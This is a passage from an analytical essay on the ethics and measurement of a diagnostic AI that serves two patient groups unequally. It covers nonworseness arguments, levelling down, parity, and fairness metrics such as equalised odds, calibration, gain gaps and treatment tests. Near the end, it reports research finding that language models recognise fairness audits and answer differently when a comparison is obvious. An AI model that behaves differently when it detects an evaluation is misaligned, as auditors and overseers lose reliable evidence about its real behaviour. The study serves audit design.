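Premise 1 is doubtful for some providers. A public health service, for example, can't choose to offer no care. Suppose it owes every patient a service that is 80% accurate and can afford to provide one. Any permissible alternative to the assistant would then be at least 80% accurate, which would be better for group B than the assistant's 75%. The service can't excuse the shortfall by pointing out that accuracy used to be 60%, just as a debtor who pays £75 of an £80 debt can't excuse hers by saying she used to pay £60.

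Private companies may also have less freedom to do nothing than they think. The philosopher Joe Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm if you can do so without making yourself or anyone else worse off and without violating any other moral constraint. In his example, Bob needs $1,000 for treatment to save his eyesight, and you offer him the money only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day. Bob's labour is worth far more than $1,000 to you, so you could make his work easier until you only just broke even. That would save his sight without leaving you worse off, so Horton thinks turning Bob away is wrong too.

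On this principle, a developer that had finished the assistant and could cover its remaining costs by selling it would be wrong to shelve it. Muñoz objects in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* that people who could exploit others don't always have the option of breaking even. Software companies don't always have it either. Before the work starts, nobody knows whether sales will repay the cost, and a company may surely decide against the risk. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for a company that hasn't started the project, but much less plausible for one with a finished product.

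Rejecting premise 1 doesn't show that releasing the assistant wrongs group B. If releasing nothing would also have been wrong, the developer can't use this defence, but its critics still have to explain what was wrong with the assistant it released.

### Whether everyone in group B gains

Premise 2 is about everyone in group B, but a gain for the group can hide losses to some of its patients.

The developer can reply that we should judge the release by people's prospects beforehand. If nobody can tell in advance which patients will lose, each patient has a 75% chance of a correct diagnosis instead of 60%. People accept vaccines on similar terms, although a few will have a bad reaction. This is a good reply as long as the losses are unpredictable.

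But suppose a fifth of group B's patients are over 70, and the assistant lowers accuracy for them from 60% to 50%. For group B's average to be 75%, accuracy for its younger patients must be 81.25%. The older patients can complain that the release has made them worse off, and the hospital can't answer them by pointing out that younger members of their ethnic group have gained. The hospital could meet this complaint without withdrawing the assistant altogether, by no longer using it for group B's patients over 70. Accuracy for them would return to 60%, and group B's average would rise to 77%.

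Premise 2 also depends on the assumption that accuracy would have stayed at 60% without the assistant. If releasing the assistant discourages a competitor from building one that works well for both groups, group B could be better off with the assistant this year but worse off over the next ten.

### Saving two children, or one

Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, Horton's "All or Nothing Problem" (2017) gives a reason to doubt premise 3. In its example, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one child by holding open a small gap, or both by holding open a larger one, and either would crush your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is a great sacrifice, but wrong to save only one child, because saving the other too would require no further sacrifice. If so, it seems to follow that anyone who isn't going to save both children should save neither,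 which is hard to believe.

This example doesn't quite refute premise 3, because the premise is only about people you make better off, and the child you leave behind is no better off than if you had done nothing. Suppose instead that both children could get out through the small gap, but one would lose a foot, while both could get out through the larger gap unhurt. You dislike the child who would lose a foot, so you hold open the small gap. She is much better off than if you had kept your arms, as you were permitted to, because she would have died. But she can still complain that you let her lose a foot for no good reason, so premise 3 is false.

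Muñoz argues that whether an act is permissible depends on the moral reasons for it and on any prerogative, or special freedom, to avoid a heavy sacrifice. An act is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh the reasons and the prerogative for the act combined. He thinks people assume that if doing nothing is permissible, anything better must be too, because they picture acts ranked from worst to best, with everything above a certain line permissible.

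The reasons for saving both children unhurt might be worth 20, the reasons for saving them with the loss of a foot 18, and the prerogative to keep your arms 25. Doing nothing scores 0 + 25, which is more than 20, so it is permissible. If you use the small gap, you lose your arms anyway and the prerogative doesn't apply. That option scores only 18, which is less than 20, so it is wrong even though there is more reason to do it (18) than to do nothing (0).

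The same reasoning applies to a developer who could have served group B better for the same money. Building nothing would have saved the developer the whole cost, but building the worse assistant instead of the better one saved nothing. If improving accuracy for group B would have doubled the budget, the developer might have had a prerogative to stop at 75% accuracy.

The closest parallel to the larger gap would be an assistant with 90% accuracy for group A and 85% for group B, at the same price. The unbiased assistant, with 85% for both, is a less exact parallel because group A would lose 5 points. A developer could cite that loss as a reason for choosing the biased assistant, though group B would have gained 10 points from the unbiased one.

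The injured child's complaint doesn't depend on what happened to the other child. If she had been alone in the building, it would have been just as wrong to let her lose a foot needlessly. So the example shows that an act can wrong someone it benefits, but not that it can wrong them because it benefits others more.

### Duties that begin when help begins

A comparative wrong requires a duty that applies only to people who choose to help, and some duties are like this. For example, a hospital with no dialysis machine treats nobody unfairly by not offering dialysis, but once it has a machine, it must not allocate treatment by race.

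Zwolinski thinks such duties are unfair to the person who helps, because she is already doing more than she has to. Faraci makes the worry clearer with an imaginary rule that you needn't give anything to charity, but if you give at all, you must give 10% of your income. That seems bizarre, because if the importance of helping people doesn't require a first donation, it is hard to see why it would require a larger one.

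Faraci answers that fair wages involve a second value, fairness, which applies only once the employer and her workers start working together. She owes them more because they have created something together and she is keeping too much of it, not because she has already helped them a little.

This answer doesn't transfer directly to the diagnostic assistant, because the inequality is between two groups of patients and the developer isn't keeping accuracy that belongs to group B. Still, fairness between recipients may also begin to matter only when there is something to distribute, as with the dialysis machine. It then requires impartiality, a duty the prejudiced developer violates. The diligent developer fulfills it by giving both groups' interests equal weight, even though the results are unequal.

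Such duties may discourage people from helping. If every release obliges a company to serve all groups impartially, some companies will release nothing, and group B will stay at 60%. That is a reason to be careful about enforcing the duty, but it doesn't show that the duty doesn't exist. Similarly, some firms would hire nobody if they had to pay fair wages, but that doesn't show that employers have no duty to pay them.

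### Equality and levelling down

Even the diligent developer has created a gap between the groups, and some critics will object to the gap itself. Making the assistant worse for group A would narrow that gap, so these critics have to say whether it would be an improvement.

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality, but for reasons other than making the outcome better. They might think, for example, that people have a right to equal shares, or that it is unfair to give a good to some people and not to others.

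Parfit separates the two views with a world divided into two halves that don't know about each other. In one version, half the people have a well-being level of 100 and the other half 200. In the other, everyone has 140. The first version has the higher average, 150, but a telic egalitarian can still think it worse because it is unequal. A deontic egalitarian can't object to the inequality, because nobody produced it and so nobody acted unjustly.

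His "Levelling Down Objection" challenges the telic view. Suppose a disaster leaves the better-off people as badly off as everyone else and helps nobody. The inequality has gone, so on the telic view something has improved. By the same reasoning, it would be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even though this would not help people who are already blind. Many people find this absurd.

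Telic egalitarians don't have to recommend any of this. Nearly all of them also care how well off people are, so they can say that a degraded assistant with 75% accuracy for both groups would be better in one way and much worse overall. Parfit objects that it wouldn't be better in any way.

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this implication of the telic view but defends the view against the objection. The objection assumes that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone, and Temkin argues against this with the example of an afterlife in which the worst sinners fare much better than the saints. That seems bad in at least one respect, even if changing it would benefit nobody. Temkin thinks undeserved inequality is bad in a similar way, because it is unfair. The example counts against the assumption, but it is weaker evidence for the value of equality, because the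 sinners have done something to deserve less, whereas group A's patients are only lucky that the software works better for them.

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, gives a less mysterious objection to inequality. He argues that the most plausible egalitarian views fit neither of Parfit's categories and hold that inequality is bad because of what it does to people's relationships. It can mark some people as inferior, give others power over them and damage their self-respect. On this view, levelling down would do some good if the better diagnoses for group A had made group B's patients feel like second-class citizens, and none if the gap had no such effects.

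But levelling down could damage relationships as well. Some methods for making AI fair level down when they close a gap by lowering accuracy for the better-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise this in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* as "strict egalitarianism by default". They argue that it can stigmatise people and weaken solidarity, and that it misses chances to help the worse-off group. Group A's patients might well resent group B if they learned that the hospital had made their own diagnoses worse for the sake of equality.

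### A deontic defence of parity

Many proposed fairness standards for algorithms require parity, meaning that some measure of performance, such as the error rate, must be the same for every group. Critics object that this could require choosing an algorithm that is worse for some groups and better for none. The philosopher Sune Holm treats this as a version of the Levelling Down Objection, and answers it by interpreting parity as deontic, that is, as a requirement of fair treatment. On this interpretation, defenders of parity needn't claim that equal error rates make the world better in any way.

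Deontic egalitarians avoid Parfit's objection because, as he notes, they can say that we have a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so benefits the people who are worse off. But anyone who says this gives up parity as a general requirement. On this view, if the only way to equalise the error rates is to misdiagnose more of group A's patients, there is no reason to do it. A defender of parity could insist that fairness requires equal error rates even then, but it is hard to see whom this would be fair to, since group B would gain nothing.

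The scope of a deontic view also depends on why its holders value equality. Suppose we are about to hand out equal shares of something when the wind scatters them unequally. Parfit points out that if we wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism, we have no reason to gather them up and redistribute them equally, because favouritism didn't cause the inequality. We might have a reason if we thought equal shares were the right result. A developer who tried hard to serve both groups equally and failed is in a similar position.

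### Three sets of options

How we judge the assistant depends on what else the developer could have chosen. In the table, "90/75" means 90% accuracy for group A and 75% for group B. Without an assistant, accuracy is 60/60.

| Options | Best for group B | What group B loses under 90/75 | Reason to prefer something else to 90/75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/60 or 90/75 | 90/75 | Nothing | 60/60 has no gap |
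| 60/60, 90/75 or 85/85 | 85/85 | 10 points | 85/85 has no gap, and group B gains 10 points while group A loses 5 |
| 60/60, 90/75 or 75/75 | 90/75 and 75/75 equally | Nothing | 60/60 and 75/75 have no gap |

The nonworseness argument and a strict parity rule each give the same verdict on 90/75 in every row. The argument allows it because group B does better than it would at 60%, while the rule forbids it because the groups end up unequal. Neither verdict depends on whether anyone could have done more for group B, which is the main difference between the second row and the others.

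Adding an option can make a previously permissible act wrong. If the building has only a small gap, you are a hero for holding it open, even though one child will lose a foot. If you could hold open a larger gap at no greater sacrifice, you should do that instead. Similarly, adding 85/85 to the developer's options gives group B's patients a complaint they would not otherwise have had, but adding 75/75 does not.

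We can reach sensible verdicts in all three rows without valuing equality. With 100 patients in each group, there are 120 correct diagnoses at 60/60, 165 at 90/75, 170 at 85/85 and 150 at 75/75. Counting correct diagnoses favours 90/75 in the first and third rows and 85/85 in the second. But it also favours 90/75 over an unbiased assistant with 80% accuracy, which would make 160 correct diagnoses. To prefer the unbiased assistant, we would have to care about equality or, like Lippert-Rasmussen, give extra weight to the worse-off. Parfit discusses giving priority to the worse-off as an alternative to egalitarianism. This view avoids the Levelling Down Objection, because making group A worse off does nothing for the worse-off.

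### Wronging people and withdrawing the system

Suppose the developer wronged group B by building the biased assistant when it could have built the unbiased one. The hospital may still be right to keep using it, because its only other option is to switch it off, which would lower accuracy for group B from 75% to 60%.

Faraci defends this combination of views in the case of sweatshops. An employer who could afford fair wages may be wrong to pay less, while outsiders would also be wrong to do anything that made the workers lose their jobs. These judgments are compatible because the employer can choose between fair wages, low wages and no job, while outsiders who may not force the employer to hire anyone can choose only between the last two. The judgments can seem inconsistent because we usually think people should prevent wrongdoing when they can. For example, bystanders should stop a surgeon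 who is about to kill one patient to save five others.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, makes a similar point about a single person's choices. It is wrong to save only one of the two children, but if you are not going to save both, you are permitted to save one. Pummer calls this a conditional permission. It is only a permission because you may instead keep your arms and save neither. If the rescue required no sacrifice, you would have to save at least one. A developer who refuses to improve an assistant that is ready for use is closer to this no-sacrifice case, because releasing it would now require very little of the developer. The developer ought to improve the assistant or, failing that, release it as it is.

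As a third option, a regulator may be able to threaten a ban by telling the developer to produce the unbiased assistant or leave the market. If the developer complies, accuracy is 85% in both groups, and if it leaves, accuracy falls to 60% in both. If the probability that it complies is *p*, group B's expected accuracy, in percent, is 85*p* + 60(1 − *p*), which is above its current 75% only if *p* is above 0.6. The average across both groups is now 82.5%, so the threat raises the expected average only if *p* is above 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that bans on exploitative deals are more likely to produce better offers when the seller has a monopoly, since a seller in a highly competitive market may have nothing better to offer.

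Whether to keep using the assistant is also separate from what the developer owes group B afterwards. A developer who could have built the unbiased assistant owes group B's patients an improvement, and perhaps compensation for the period before it arrives. Compensating individuals would be hard, because about 10 in every 100 are worse off than they would have been with the unbiased assistant, and nobody may be able to tell which. The diligent developer has no such wrong to correct, but should tell doctors about the gap so that they don't trust the assistant too much with group B's patients, and should keep looking for better data.

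Some remedies leave the software unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts banning exploitative deals with giving vulnerable people the resources to refuse them. The developer could similarly pay for a second doctor to review group B's diagnoses. If the reviews corrected 10 of the 25 mistakes in every 100 cases and introduced no new ones, group B would reach the 85% it would have had with the unbiased assistant, and group A would keep its 90%.

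## What fairness metrics detect: levels, gaps, gains and treatment

A hospital checking how well its diagnostic assistant serves group B will probably start with a fairness metric, which measures how far a system's decisions differ between groups or fall short of some standard. The best-known metrics use only three facts about each patient: her group (G), the assistant's diagnosis (Ŷ, which is 1 if it reports the disease and 0 if it doesn't) and whether she has the disease (Y, which is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't). In the formulas below, P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G = A) is the share of group A's patients in whom the assistant reports the disease.

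### Rates that have to match

Five common metrics require some rate to be the same in both groups.

| Metric | Formula | What it requires of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G = B) | It reports the disease equally often in each group |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = B) | It finds the same share of each group's ill patients |
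| Equalised odds | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1 | It also wrongly diagnoses the same share of each group's healthy patients |
| Accuracy parity | P(Ŷ = Y ∣ G = A) = P(Ŷ = Y ∣ G = B) | It is right equally often in each group |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, G = B) | When it reports the disease, it is equally likely to be right in each group |

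The table covers calibration for yes-or-no diagnoses. An assistant that states probabilities is calibrated if 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of having the disease do have it, and the same holds for every other probability. The hospital example has so far used accuracy parity, which the assistant misses by 15 percentage points. This difference in what the two groups end up with is the level gap.

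Demographic parity ignores who actually has the disease, so a perfect assistant would fail it if the disease were more common in one group. An imperfect assistant could pass by diagnosing group A carefully and group B almost at random, as long as it reported the disease equally often in both. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that this can easily happen when a developer has little data on one group, and introduce equal opportunity and equalised odds as alternatives.

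Equal rates of treatment can also hide unequal benefits. Suppose an assistant recommends treatment for 50 out of every 100 patients in each group. In group A, 45 of those 50 are ill, but in group B only 30 are. If treatment does 10 units of good to an ill patient and 3 units of harm to a healthy one, group A gains 435 units and group B 240. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, object that the classical metrics implicitly count a positive decision as equally good for everyone. They prefer to give each combination of decision and true condition its own value, then compare the groups' average values.

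Reasonable-sounding metrics can disagree about the same assistant. Suppose it finds 80% of ill patients and wrongly diagnoses 10% of healthy ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. If 50 of every 100 patients in group A have the disease, the assistant reports 45 cases, of which 40 are real (89%). If only 20 of every 100 patients in group B have it, the assistant reports 24 cases, of which 16 are real (67%). A positive diagnosis is therefore less reliable in group B, and calibration fails. Accuracy parity also fails, this time to group A's disadvantage, because the assistant is right about 85% of group A's patients and 88% of group B's. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect assistant generally can't satisfy both equalised odds and calibration, so changing the software wouldn't remove the conflict.

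### Minimum levels and similar patients

Two other metrics use final rates without requiring them to match. Worst-group performance is the result for the group that does worst, which for accuracy is the smaller of P(Ŷ = Y ∣ G = A) and P(Ŷ = Y ∣ G = B). An assistant with 90% accuracy for group A and 75% for group B scores 75%, as does one with 75% for both, so levelling down can't improve the score. A minimum rate requires P(Ŷ = Y ∣ G = g) ≥ m for every group g, where m is a fixed figure such as the medical authorities' 80%.

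All these metrics use averages. They therefore allow any amount of unfairness to individuals, according to *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), as long as it balances out within the group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness instead, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and x′, the condition is

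D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d is how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes for x, and D is the distance between two sets of probabilities. If two patients are 0.1 apart, their chances of a positive diagnosis may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The difficult part is supplying d. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could do this, and want the measure to be public and open to revision. In medicine, whoever sets the measure would have to decide whether a faint rash on one patient's skin is similar to a bright rash on another's.

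Counterfactual fairness, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced, compares a person with herself. For a patient in group B with characteristics x, it requires

P(Ŷ[G := A] = y ∣ X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ[G := B] = y ∣ X = x, G = B)

for each possible diagnosis y, and the same for patients in group A. The square brackets mean "if her group had been". To work this out, an analyst needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else on the patient's record. She uses the record to estimate background facts, such as how severe the disease is, then changes the group in the model and recalculates the symptoms and the diagnosis.

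*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) explains that a developer can guarantee counterfactual fairness by using only information that group membership doesn't influence. But if the disease's symptoms differ in group B, the developer couldn't use them. Counterfactual fairness also doesn't take accuracy into account, according to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). An assistant that diagnosed every patient by tossing a coin would satisfy both counterfactual and individual fairness.

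### What the standard metrics leave out

These metrics differ in whether they compare groups or people with each other or test each of them against a standard. They also differ in whether they measure final levels, gains over a baseline, or treatment, meaning how the system handles a particular person.

| | Compares groups or people | Tests each against a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Final levels | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds, accuracy parity, calibration of yes-or-no diagnoses, worst-group performance | Minimum rates, calibration of stated probabilities |
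| Gains over a baseline | None | None |
| Treatment | Individual fairness, counterfactual fairness | None |

(Worst-group performance is a borderline case, because it compares groups only to find the lowest.)

Most fairness metrics measure only final outcome levels, so they can miss unequal treatment. Two well-known exceptions, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness, assess treatment, but auditors often can't use them. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, left both out of a large comparison of methods for making image software fairer. They explain that similarity between images of people is hard to specify and that most datasets lack a causal model.

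The complaint also leaves out the empty row in the table. The standard metrics don't measure gains, and those based on G, Ŷ and Y can't, because these data don't show how well the doctors would have done without the assistant.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that virtually all fairness metrics are comparative, so they can't detect non-comparative injustice. They give the example of a judge who denies parole to every prisoner without considering the facts of any case. The judge satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, since nobody in any group gets parole, but many of the prisoners have suffered an injustice. A minimum parole rate for deserving prisoners would detect this injustice, because the judge's rate is zero. That supports their argument, since a minimum rate is one of the few metrics that aren't comparative.

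### Comparing decisions with the right decisions

The empty space in the bottom right of the table is for a metric that tests how a system treats each person against a standard. Telukunta and Nadendla (2020), in *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems*, proposed one and called it non-comparative fairness. An auditor decides what the right output would be for each person. If f(x) is the auditor's answer for person x, g(x) is the system's, and d is the distance between two answers, the system is fair if

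d(g(x), f(x)) < ε for every x

where ε is the largest error that the auditor will tolerate. How the system treats anyone else makes no difference to whether it has treated x correctly.

*Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2021) proves that a system that meets this condition by staying close to a fair auditor must also be roughly fair by several comparative metrics. For individual fairness, the proof needs only the triangle inequality. Suppose an expert panel estimates each patient's chance of having a disease, and its estimates for similar patients never differ by more than 5 points. If the assistant is always within 10 points of the panel, its estimates for two similar patients can differ by at most 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 points.

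The result depends on the auditor's judgment, as Telukunta and Nadendla acknowledge. If the experts learned to recognise the disease from pictures of group A's patients, they and the assistant might agree about group B and both be wrong. The condition is also very strict because it covers every patient. With yes-or-no diagnoses, one mistake is enough to fail, so an assistant with 90% accuracy for group A and 75% for group B would fail in both groups. To learn which group it serves worse, the hospital would have to count the mistakes in each, which means measuring levels again.

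The Objective Fairness Index combines a standard with a comparison. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, define a group's benefit as the share of its members who get a positive prediction, and its expected benefit as the share who should have got one, judging by the true answers. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(false positives − false negatives) ÷ number of people

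The index is this figure for one group minus the figure for the other. If it is zero, the two groups got too much or too little to the same extent.

Briscoe and Gebremedhin designed the index to fit *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a promotion test because of the racial pattern in its results. In their simplified version, one group has 6 candidates, of whom 1 is qualified, and the other has 18, of whom 7 are qualified. If the city uses the test, it promotes 1 person from the smaller group and 8 from the larger, including 1 who is unqualified. The index is 0 − 1/18, or about −0.06. If the city discards the test and promotes nobody, the promotion rates are equal, but the index is −1/6 + 7/18, or about 0.22. The index therefore shows more bias when the city discards the test, which is consistent with the Court's ruling.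 However, 0.22 is below Briscoe and Gebremedhin's general threshold for bias, which is as high as 0.3, though they advise using a lower one where better predictions are possible.

The index works badly for the diagnostic assistant because opposite mistakes cancel out. With 200 patients in each group, the assistant makes 20 mistakes in group A and 50 in group B. If half of each group's mistakes are missed diseases and half are false alarms, both groups score zero and so does the index, despite the 30 extra mistakes in group B. The index also counts a false alarm as a benefit, which makes sense when the mistake leads to an undeserved promotion but not when it leads to unnecessary surgery. Nor does it measure gains, because its "expected benefit" is what people should have got rather than what they would have got without the system.

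### Four assistants

Measuring a group's gain requires knowing how the group fared before the system, or estimating how it would have fared without the system. The gain gap is the difference between the two groups' gains. Gains can also be measured as the share of the shortfall from 100% that the system closes. For example, an assistant that raises accuracy from 60% to 90% cuts the shortfall from 40 points to 10, closing three quarters of it. A no-harm condition requires that no group do worse than under a stated baseline. In the following table, the baseline is having no assistant.

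| Assistant | Group A | Group B | Level gap | Gain gap | Shortfall closed, A and B | No harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% to 90% | 60% to 75% | 15 points, A ahead | 15 points, A gains more | 75% and 37.5% | Pass |
| Narrowing | 80% to 90% | 40% to 70% | 20 points, A ahead | 20 points, B gains more | 50% and 50% | Pass |
| Closing | 50% to 80% | 70% to 80% | None | 20 points, A gains more | 60% and 33% | Pass |
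| Even | 60% to 75% | 60% to 75% | None | None | 37.5% and 37.5% | Pass |

Three measures calculated from the same four numbers give different results for the narrowing assistant. Group A has the higher final accuracy, group B gains more points, and the assistant closes the same share of the shortfall in both groups, because it halves each group's error rate. An auditor who saw only the final figures would rate it the least equal of the four assistants, although it cut the gap between the groups from 40 points to 20.

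With the closing assistant, both groups end at the same level, but group A gains three times as much as group B. Whether group B has reason to complain depends on why its gain was smaller. Group B started 20 points ahead, so it had less left to gain. But if the developer could have raised both groups to 90% and stopped working on group B once group A had caught up, group B's patients missed out on a further 10 points.

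Levels and gains can show different gaps because the level gap afterwards equals the level gap beforehand plus the gain gap, where each gap is group A's figure minus group B's. For the narrowing assistant that is 40 − 20 = 20, and for the closing assistant it is −20 + 20 = 0. So if two groups start out unequal, no system can give them equal gains and also equal final levels.

Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for services such as housing in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*. They measure a person's improvement over the least beneficial service she could have received, and her regret, which is how far she falls short of the most beneficial one. For any way of allocating the services, the difference between two groups' average improvements plus the difference between their average regrets equals the difference in how much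 they could have gained on average. So if one group could have gained more than the other, the groups must differ in average improvement, average regret or both.

A system can favour one group when measured by improvement and the other when measured by regret. The narrowing assistant is an example if the best possible outcome is 100% accuracy, because group B has improved by 20 points more than group A but is still 20 points further from that outcome. Mashiat and colleagues found the same conflict in the records of 3,375 homeless households in one American city. For households without children, the best service would have raised the chance of staying out of the homeless system by an average of 7 percentage points compared with the worst service. For households with children, the average difference was 4 points. The city's actual allocation favoured one of these groups when measured by improvement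 and the other when measured by regret.

Which group appears to gain more can depend on whether gains are measured by subtracting or dividing. In one of Mashiat and colleagues' simulations, three services give members of one group average benefits of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and members of the other 0.4, 0.5 and 0.63. If everyone receives a service at random, the first group's average benefit is 0.3 and the second's is 0.51. Compared with what each group would get from its worst service, the second group gains more in absolute terms (0.11 compared with 0.10), but the first gains more in proportion (50% compared with about 28%).

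### How much each group could have gained

The share of the shortfall closed avoids penalising a system for helping a group that had little left to gain. But it assumes that 100% is within reach for everyone. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, replace 100% with the best result that the same type of model could achieve if it served only that group. Their measure for group g is

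(baseline error − actual error) ÷ (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

This can reverse the verdict on the original assistant. If no model could exceed 75% for group B, group B has received all of its possible gain, and its score is 100%. If a model serving only group A could reach 100%, group A's score is 75%. But if a model serving only group B could have reached 90%, group B has received only half of its possible gain (15 points out of 30).

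Such differences in potential were common in the data that Han and colleagues studied. They predicted American workers' incomes from one fact at a time, such as age or education, and compared either men with women or white workers with non-white workers in each state. The possible improvements were roughly equal for the two groups in only 27% of the 400 combinations of fact, comparison and state, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. In North Dakota, knowing workers' ages could improve the predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

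The measure's weakness is that what counts as achievable depends on the type of model and the information it receives. Age may predict one group's incomes poorly when education would predict them well. Similarly, if the hospital never records the symptoms that matter most in group B, 75% might be the best any model could do with its records, and the assistant would get a perfect score for group B. Better records could raise that limit, so the developer's score would partly reward a failure to collect them. Han and colleagues don't claim that their measure is best everywhere, and they advise choosing a measure based on the properties that matter in each case.

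Patients' complaints can also help in choosing a metric. The level gap is the relevant measure for someone who thinks everyone should face the same risk of misdiagnosis. The gain gap is more useful for checking whether a new system has spread its benefits evenly, especially if the groups started at the same level. If they didn't, the share of the possible gain that each group received is a better guide to whether the developer made an equal effort for both, provided someone can honestly estimate what was possible.

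The no-harm condition doesn't distinguish between the four assistants, because it compares each group with its own past. Changing the baseline can make it stricter. Tan and colleagues compare a model adjusted for fairness with an ordinary one, and require that the adjustment not raise the error in any group. If the ordinary model were the original assistant, replacing it with an unbiased one that achieved 85% in both groups would fail this test, because group A would lose 5 points. Levelling down to 75% would also fail, but leaving the original assistant unchanged would pass.

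### Testing treatment directly

A treatment test checks whether a system would handle the same person or request differently if only the group changed. In the simplest version, an auditor copies a patient's record, changes the recorded ethnicity and compares the two diagnoses. Many AI systems give varying answers to identical inputs, so the auditor should also run unchanged copies and subtract that ordinary variation. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) describes such an audit for systems that listen and reply in speech. The auditors play pairs of recordings with the same words and speaking style but voices that differ in one attribute, such as the speaker's sex, and measure how much the replies differ. They measure accuracy separately, using questions about what the speaker said.

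The two measurements need to be separate because neither can be inferred from the other. Two developers' assistants could both produce the original results for different reasons. One developer sends group B's records to a cheaper model, and changing "B" to "A" on those records would raise accuracy for the same patients from 75% to 85%. The other uses one model for everyone but trained it on very few patients from group B. That model ignores the ethnicity field, so the same change would have no effect. Both assistants would still have the same level gap, gain gap and share of the shortfall closed.

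Hardt and colleagues call a metric "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of groups, predictions and true outcomes. They proved that two systems can have the same joint distribution even though they work in ways that people would judge differently. Every oblivious metric, including their own equal opportunity and equalised odds, gives both systems the same result.

Treatment can be unequal even when every measure in the table of four assistants is equal. Suppose the disease is easier for software to recognise in group B, so the developer of the even assistant uses a cheaper model for that group. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75% in both groups. But if group A's model would have been 85% accurate for group B, then group B's patients have lost 10 points because of their ethnicity, and only a treatment test would detect this.

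Conversely, a treatment test can miss unequal results. The developer who ignored ethnicity and trained on few of group B's records passes the simple version, although that negligence made group B's diagnoses worse. The test can also raise a false alarm when an assistant needs to know a patient's ethnicity to interpret a photograph of her skin correctly, because changing the ethnicity field will then change the diagnosis. So the auditor has to check whether group B's patients would have got better diagnoses as members of group A, not just different ones.

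Finding the mechanism behind a disparity doesn't show who is to blame for it. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that demographic parity fails in American higher education for both black and East Asian students, because each group's share of places differs from that of white students. But discrimination helps explain why black students are behind white students, while East Asian students are ahead of them despite facing discrimination. They add that even causal metrics don't establish whether the institution making today's decisions caused a disparity or is responsible for removing it.

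### Problems with changing only the group

When auditors test a system that reads ordinary text, they usually signal a person's group with a name. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that make decisions, uses applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. But a name that suggests race also suggests social class and may be more or less familiar, so *AgentFairBench* treats any difference it finds as a response to everything the name conveys, not to race alone.

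The design of a test can affect its result as much as the group being tested. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) took 12 of these profiles in each of hiring, lending and medical triage, put 40 names on them, and sent more than 40,000 requests to five language models. It found no demographic difference that remained significant after statistical correction, but it found several ways such tests can mislead.

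Models can recognise side-by-side fairness tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications together under names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties reveal nothing specific to race. When asked an open question about the purpose of the racial comparison, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the comparison by mixing strong and weak applications, and balanced the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models then mentioned a fairness test only about 2% of the time.

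Being listed first also improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any demographic effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. An auditor who always put the white applicant first could mistake this effect for racial bias. In another part of the study, an apparent penalty for black applicants almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for black and white names having been on different applications.

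Lily Hu's objection about what to hold fixed applies to these tests too. Suppose a disease causes a bright rash in group A and a faint one in group B. If an auditor changes only the ethnicity on a group B patient's record, the recorded rash stays faint. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) replies that a properly specified causal model also changes whatever depends on the group, which here would include the rash.

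As *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) observes, counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone decides which alternative worlds to consider and how close they are to the actual one. That decision can determine whether an assistant passes the test. Suppose a diagnostic assistant ignores ethnicity and recognises bright rashes but often misses faint ones, and it has missed a disease in a patient with a faint rash. If the auditor changes only the patient's recorded ethnicity, the diagnosis stays the same and the assistant passes. If she also changes the rash to a bright one, the assistant detects the disease, and it fails because its diagnosis has changed.

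## Which people a fairness metric should compare

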